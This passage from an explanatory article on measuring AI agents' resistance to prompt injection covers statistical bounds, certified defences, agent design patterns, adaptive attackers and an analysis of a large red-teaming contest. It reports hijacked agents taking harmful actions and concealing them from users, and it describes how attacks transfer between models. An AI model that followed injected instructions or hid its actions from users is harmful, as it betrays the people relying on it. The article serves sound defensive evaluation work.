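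But suppose one kind of attack always works and makes up one in 5,000 of the attacks that this attacker tends to produce. There would be a 5% chance that the 15,000 attacks included none of that kind, so the data can't rule it out at the usual level. An attacker who knew about it would use it every time, so the 0.02% bound is compatible with a 100% success rate.

The attacker in that study adapted to the defence, so the result is much more reassuring than 15,000 failed static attacks would be. But it covers only one automated attacker, and others may try different approaches.

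### Proofs for every attack in a class

An upper bound on the success rate of all attacks requires a mathematical proof or a system design that rules attacks out, and either covers only a stated class of attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) give one such proof for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class the classifier picks most often.

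Suppose the classifier picks the winning class on at least a share p_A of noisy copies and any other class on at most p_B. Then no change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a z-score, so Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, R is 0.64.

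The proof works because changing the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes can't change much. With two classes, the winner keeps at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) of the votes after a change of size d, even for the worst possible classifier. This share stays above half if d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

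The method estimates p_A and p_B by sampling, so the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, which the tester chooses in advance. This kind of interval does hold against an adaptive attacker, because the defender draws the noise and the attacker cannot influence the draw.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker makes only small changes to a picture, so it doesn't cover swapping the picture for another one. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of images against changes of size 0.5, but only 12% against changes of size 3. A change of size 1 is enough to alter 100 pixel values by about a tenth of their range.

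The method also doesn't carry over directly to text, because adding Gaussian noise to words has no clear meaning, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains. SmoothLLM instead makes random changes to characters in the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumed that any attack fails completely once at least k characters change.

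*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds and replaces it with a weaker one, that the attack then fails with probability at least 1 − ε. The evidence for the weaker assumption comes from experiments with two known attack methods, so the guarantee is only as good as the evidence that future attacks will behave like those two. An attacker could search for prompts that still work after characters are changed.

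### Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

A more promising approach for AI agents is to accept that injected text may fool the model, and to prevent the model from taking harmful actions when it does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. One way is to have the agent plan its tool calls from the user's request before reading anything else. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes related systems that label each piece of data by its source and track it, so that untrusted data never influences the planning. Ordinary code enforces these rules, so injected text can't override them, however it is worded.

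These guarantees hold only if the labels are right and the rules forbid the harmful action. The labels will be wrong if someone tricks the user into pasting untrusted text into a request. Fixing the list of tool calls in advance isn't always enough to prevent harm either. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the file has to supply the amount and the payee. The guarantees also cover only actions, so injected text could still distort a summary that the user relies on.

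Such designs also make agents less flexible. Some requests, such as "do everything on my to-do list", require the agent to take instructions from a document. Ma and colleagues found that, with no defence, the standard static attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on such requests and 43% to 64% of the time on more specific ones. CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, was the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but on four of the five models it also reduced success at ordinary tasks the most.

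Adaptive tests have produced less evidence about these designs than about filters. Nasr and colleagues left out designs that fix the plan in advance, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. The test used one small model and one hand-written attack template, so it is only mild support for the design. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a stronger attacker reached 7.7%. Progent's checks follow fixed rules, but a language model writes those rules and may write bad ones.

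### The cost of the first success

Even if every defence eventually fails, testers can measure how much effort each one takes to break, such as the number of queries, the hours of expert work or the money spent before the first confirmed success. This measure is relevant to the many attackers who give up when an attack takes more effort than it is worth.

Nasr and colleagues report that, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, their search needed a median of 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. PIGuard therefore made the search about three and a half times as long, which is some improvement but not much of an obstacle to an automated attacker.

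These medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, and this can be misleading when there are many of them. Here are some of the results for GPT-5 Mini:

| Defence | Scenarios broken within 800 queries | Median queries, broken scenarios only | Median queries, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 58 | at least 58 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 69% | 38 | at least 38 |
| Spotlighting | 47% | 73.5 | over 800 |
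| PIGuard | 49% | 82 | over 800 |

The search failed on more than half the scenarios with Spotlighting, so the median number of queries over all scenarios must be above 800. Judging by the published medians alone, Spotlighting seems to slow attacks only slightly, and Prompt Sandwiching seems to make them easier. A tester can avoid this problem by plotting the share of all scenarios broken, including those never broken in the total, against the number of queries.

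After the first success, later ones can take almost no effort. An attacker might need 14 ideas to break system A, but can then use the same attack for every other goal without further work. CAISI's attacks kept working in environments the team hadn't designed them for. A useful report therefore gives the effort needed both to find an attack and to reuse it on a new goal. Both are likely to fall as automated attackers improve, so old measurements will overstate the protection.

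### Objections to adaptive tests

Adaptive tests, such as a contest with hundreds of participants, can be expensive. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo partly to address this. A language model proposes attacks over six rounds for each target, and its only feedback is whether they succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, even six rounds raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%. Cheaper tests give weaker lower bounds, but a developer who can't afford a large contest can still do much better than a static list of attacks.

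Human attacks are also hard to reproduce because two teams won't have the same ideas. Ma and colleagues criticise the use of people in some of Nasr and colleagues' attacks for this reason. But other researchers can confirm that a system is vulnerable by rerunning a successful attack, without repeating the search that found it. Publishing the attacks makes this easier, but also gives developers another static set to train against.

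The tester's skill affects the result too. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tried two automated methods on the same small model, and one succeeded 45.2% of the time and the other 24.1%. The better method's success rate also depended on which language model wrote the attacks. Stronger models wrote better ones, while some safety-trained models refused to write any. An unskilled tester makes a system look more secure than it is, so anyone who claims that a system is secure has to show that the testers were skilled, for instance by having them break a similar system first.

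For anyone choosing between systems, the most serious objection to adaptive testing is that its results are hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own figures aren't necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's set-up and picked the attack they thought most likely to work. Results for a single defence can also vary widely. Against PIGuard, Ma and colleagues' attacker succeeded 28% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Nasr and colleagues' attacker succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues' attacker could see the filter's confidence scores and had a much larger budget.

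Running the same automated attacker against every system removes some of this variation. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) does this on one small model and compares the best static attack on each defence with the best adaptive one. Several defences with low attack success rates under static attack, including PIGuard and MELON, had rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack. A single attacker may still suit one defence better than another. AutoDojo was the strongest of five adaptive attacks against most defences, but a different attack did better against one. It is safer to use several attackers and take the highest rate for each system.

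### Why testing cannot show that a system is secure

The difference between successful and failed attacks is one case of a more general point that Herley (2016) makes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. People can observe that a system is insecure when someone breaks it, but they can't observe that it is secure. A system with no known failures may be secure, or its first failure may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, which doesn't show that the password was safe.

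Proofs have this problem too, because they start from assumptions about the attacker. A successful attack may reveal that a proof was wrong to assume attackers can't do something. But if a proof assumes that attackers can and will do something, a period without attacks doesn't refute that assumption, however long it lasts.

Herley's argument is also awkward for people who demand ever stronger defences. People can correct the claim that a defence is sufficient when it turns out to be wrong, but no observation could refute the claim that a defence is necessary, so security advice tends to accumulate. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) is more optimistic, comparing security claims to scientific theories and mathematical theorems, which improve as people find counterexamples.

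Adaptive tests supply counterexamples, but their conclusions can also be unfalsifiable if the tester describes the attacker only vaguely. Herley cites the phrase "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" as a condition too vague for anyone to show it had been met. A developer could instead claim that ten experienced testers with full knowledge of the defence won't break it in 100 hours. Another team could test that claim and might disprove it.

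## Checking a published comparison and writing a sound one

In March 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the results of a public contest in indirect prompt injection. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked best, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked worst, with 8.5%. Most of the problems with pairwise comparisons appear in these results, and the organisers published enough detail for a reader to check each one.

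Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and put the participant's text somewhere the agent would read it. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for, but not which model they were attacking. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) counted an attack only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Program code checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. Four scenarios were a pilot, so the results for individual models cover at most 37.

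### What the headline rate counts

The 0.5% is a share of attempts, including all the failures of people who were still learning what works. The same contest and its follow-up tests give several other rates for Claude Opus 4.5:

| What the rate counts | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action, hidden or not | about 2% |
| Successful attacks on all 13 models, rerun on Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
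| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) |
| Successful attacks on Opus 4.5 itself, rerun on it | 50% or more |

At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of the 37 scenarios. Its attack success rate was 17 times that of Opus 4.5 when measured per attempt, but less than three times when measured per scenario.

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same 0.5% chance of success, 12,000 attempts spread evenly over 37 scenarios would have broken about 30 of them. They broke only 13, so the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, as system D's failures were in the example of repeated attempts. The 0.5% average is therefore little reassurance to a company whose product resembles one of those 13 scenarios.

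The "about 2%" estimates how often Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, whether or not its reply concealed it. An attack counted as a success only if the reply also passed a concealment check, which happened for 23.7% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions and about 53% of Gemini's. Dividing the success rates by these figures gives harmful actions in about 2% and 16% of attempts, so the gap shrinks from 17-fold to about eightfold. Measuring concealment is sensible because a user who sees the attack may be able to limit the damage. But if the action is deleting files, an honest report afterwards may not help much.

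### How precise the rates are

For tool-use scenarios, the organisers report a success rate of 4.82% over all models, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. A reader can work backwards from the interval to the number of independent attempts it implies:

n = p(1 − p) / (half-width/1.96)² = 0.0482 × 0.9518 / (0.0014/1.96)² ≈ 90,000

These 90,000 attempts came from a few hundred people working on at most 18 scenarios, so each scenario received about 5,000 attempts. If outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 4,999 × 0.01 ≈ 51. The interval becomes √51 ≈ 7.1 times as wide, running from roughly 3.8% to 5.8%, and the 90,000 attempts provide about as much information as 1,800 independent ones.

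The 0.01 is an assumption, but probably a low one. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about two percentage points in success rates between scenarios, which isn't much when the average is nearly 5%.

The wider interval weakens the evidence for the contest's finding that agents were more vulnerable in tool use than in coding (2.51%). The gap is 26 standard errors if attempts are independent, but at most 3.5 if the correlation is 0.01 in both settings. With a correlation of a little over 0.03, it would no longer be significant. The organisers suggest that coding scenarios were harder to attack because they used transcripts of real coding sessions. That may well be right, but with so few scenarios of each type, the difference could also come from which scenarios they happened to write.

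### A few people found much of what worked

Attempts cluster by participant as well as by scenario. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the successes, so the results mostly describe what 50 people tried.

The organisers also looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one person, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people supplied the groups that ranked second, third and fourth by number of scenarios, one each, and nine people contributed to the fifth.

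If the participant who wrote the largest group of attacks hadn't entered, some models' success rates would probably have been lower. The counts for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked widely. Intervals based on the number of attempts don't account for this luck. Leaving out one group at a time, as described earlier for single attacks, would show whether any model's position depends on one person's idea.

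### Attacks on strong models work on weak ones

After the contest, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, the easiest target in the reruns, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A static test's result depends heavily on where its attacks came from. Against Opus 4.5, attacks found on GPT-5 or Grok 4 succeeded 1% to 5% of the time, those found on Sonnet 4.5 more than 10%, and those found on Opus 4.5 itself at least half the time. The overall success rate of 2.5% is an average across all the attacks, of which 344 were found on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 on Opus 4.5. Those 44 probably produced about a third of Opus 4.5's failures in the reruns.

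Gray Swan has published 95 of the attacks on Qwen. It responsibly chose attacks that had failed on all the closed models, so anyone who runs them on a closed model should expect a success rate near zero, whatever the model's weaknesses.

The pattern is striking, but Dziemian overstates it in concluding that an attacker who cracks the most robust model will "likely crack everything". Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 still failed more often than not on the most resistant of the other models. With 44 attacks, the 95% interval for the success rate on that model runs from about 30% to 59%, and it should be wider because the attacks came from only 13 scenarios.

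### Unequal effort, and the organisers' own caveats

Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600. GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main waves. Three models couldn't read images, so they weren't tested on the eight computer-use scenarios, where attacks on Gemini succeeded most often (16.2%, against 8.9% in tool use). Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have ranked last, but by a much smaller margin.

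The organisers disclose most of this. They warn that because effort was uneven, the absolute rates shouldn't be read as measures of security in real deployments. They ran each attack only once per model during the contest, and many failed when repeated on the same model. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning by default and asked companies to remove extra filters, so the ranking compares models rather than the products people use.

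The paper describes its rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injected message, because real attackers wouldn't see the whole conversation. This is doubtful. It may be true of an attacker as skilled as the average participant, but an attacker who has one of the 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 could expect to succeed about half the time in the right scenario, roughly 100 times the supposed upper bound.

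Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and its models came out best. Keeping the models anonymous makes favouritism difficult, and government institutes in the US and UK gave feedback, but readers should know about the connection.

### What the ranking still supports

The contest proves that attackers could hijack all 13 models. It also gives strong evidence that Opus 4.5 is harder to hijack than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Treating each scenario as a single pair gives a fairer test than comparing attempts. In 24 scenarios someone broke Gemini but nobody broke Opus 4.5, and the reverse never happened, so the exact McNemar p-value is about 10⁻⁷. Gemini received 60% more attempts, but it's hard to believe that another 7,600 attempts on Opus 4.5 would have broken most of the 24 scenarios that the first 12,000 didn't. The models' ranking also stayed largely the same as attempts accumulated,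 and the more vulnerable models hadn't attracted noticeably more attackers.

CAISI, the US agency that helped analyse the data, gets the wording about right in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It reports that the models "differed sharply in how many successful attacks were found", which is a claim about the search and its results.

Small gaps deserve less trust. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. If each model received 20,000 attempts, roughly the average, this gap would be 2.8 standard errors assuming independent attempts, and a design effect of about two would make it nonsignificant. A design effect of two is easy to reach with over 500 attempts per scenario.

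### How the order changed later

Gray Swan regularly adds attacks from new contests to the benchmark used in Anthropic's recent system cards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) discusses the July result mentioned earlier, a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives 4.8% for Opus 5 with the same number of attempts. Between the two results, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the test added a safeguard that passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing a new model's September score with Opus 5's July score would therefore mean comparing results from two different tests.

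The September card also leaves out models that participants had attacked in recent contests. This rule is sound because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than models nobody had attacked. Anyone building a test set from past attacks could use the same rule.

The card's other tests show how far a ranking can depend on the attacker. Two versions of Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios:

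| Model | Benchmark, success within 15 attempts | Older Shade, share of attempts | Stronger Shade, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.7% | 86.9% |

Each column ranks the three models in a different order. Opus 5 is the most robust against the older Shade and the least robust against the stronger attacker. The benchmark also covers tool use and computer use, so its column differs from the others in more than the attacker. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker's threat model highly permissive because that attacker was trained on the same scenarios used to test it.

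The safeguard makes these results harder to interpret. In the stronger test, it sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on one of those requests. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, but the safeguard may have left it the easier ones, so the lack of successful attacks on them doesn't show that it is almost unbreakable. The 56.9% measures the combined system that users get, and is weak evidence about the model named in the table.

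### A reporting template

At the end of their paper, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, choose quantities that support the intended claim, check that the goals really are harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. They also warn that researchers often can't repair a faulty comparison afterwards unless they kept very detailed records. Testers should therefore save one row per attempt, with the system and its settings, the goal, the attack and its author, the attempt number, the full response and the judge's verdict. They can calculate every figure in the template below from this file.

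The filled-in template uses the running example, in which systems A and B each face 20 attacks on 50 goals. The judge's row also assumes that people read all 150 apparent successes, along with 100 randomly chosen failures from each system, and never disagreed with the judge.

| Claim | Number that supports it | Interval or bound | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model: the attacker knows these 20 attacks and can see which ones work | 20 attacks, 50 goals | None | Attackers with other attacks or goals |
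| Equal budgets: both systems faced the same test | 1,000 items each, one attempt per item | Exact | Whether equal budgets suit both systems |
| Average: A may fall less often than B | 5% against 10% of items | Difference from 17 points in A's favour to 7 in B's, clustered by attack and goal | Everything about the best attack |
| Worst category: A is far worse than B in one | 90 points worse | At least 73 points, allowing for 20 categories | Categories outside the test |
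| Strongest attack: one attack beats A completely | 100% of goals on A, 10% on B | A at least 89%, B at most 27%, allowing for 20 attacks | Stronger attacks that nobody tried |
| Any attack: B resists the whole set far better | 100% of goals on A, 10% on B | A at least 94%, B at most 20% | The same |
| Curve over k: A is safer only against a single random attack | With 1, 2, 3 and 20 different attacks per goal: 5%, 10%, 15% and 100% on A, always 10% on B | At k = 20, as for any attack | Repeats of the same attack |
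| Adaptive attacker: no claim | Not tested | None | Whether a search would break B too |
| Judge: no errors found | 0 of 150 successes and 0 of 200 failures misjudged | At most 3% of each system's failures are missed successes | Errors that the human readers share |

As before, each attack is its own category, so the worst-category and strongest-attack rows use the same data. The bounds in those two rows and in the any-attack row treat goals as independent.

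The row for an adaptive attacker should stay in the table, marked "not tested". Without it, readers could easily miss that the evidence for B comes from 20 old attacks.

Even with the 3% bound on missed successes in the judge's row, about 27 of B's 900 failures could really be successes. If each fell on a different one of the 45 goals that seem safe, B's any-attack rate would rise from 10% to 64%, while its average success rate would rise by less than three points. To rule out such a large rise in the any-attack rate, people would have to check many more of B's failures, particularly on those 45 goals.

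A tester could write from this table: "Against an attacker who can choose among these 20 published attacks, B is much harder to break than A, pending a fuller check of B's apparent failures. Their average success rates don't differ significantly. We didn't test attackers who develop new attacks."

### Signs of an overclaim

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on zero successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, the true success rate on similar scenarios could still be about 2.3%. The article also reports a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, which suggests the problem isn't solved. In September, Anthropic said it had first generated its browser attacks by testing Claude Opus 4.7, and that they still worked on newer models without extra safeguards. Schneier on Security, discussing Opus 5, concludes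 only that developers are getting much better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases, which the results support.

A reviewer can look for these signs:

- The conclusion is about security, but the only number is an average over attempts or a fixed list of attacks. Ask for the results by attack and by scenario.
- The unit is missing or has changed. The March contest counted conversations, while Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now describes attempts as user messages. The 0.3% it gives for the best model in a November contest may not be comparable with Opus 4.5's 0.5%.
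- The interval is too narrow for the number of scenarios, attacks or people. Work back to the implied number of independent attempts, as above.
- The report gives a success rate without the number of attempts allowed, or compares rates with different numbers.
- A report of no successful attacks gives no upper bound and doesn't describe how hard the attackers tried.
- The authors treat a nonsignificant result as a finding. Dziemian writes that capability and robustness were "weakly correlated at best". The correlation between a science benchmark and the attack success rate was −0.31 across 13 models, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so more capable models could be considerably more robust.
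- The attacks came from testing one of the systems in the comparison, or someone filtered them by what worked on another.
- A safeguard, filter or substitute model produced some of the answers, and the report credits the named model with the result.
- The ranking comes from a single attacker. Ask whether a stronger one gives the same order.
- The authors report the judge's accuracy only as an overall figure. Ask for it by system and by attack method.
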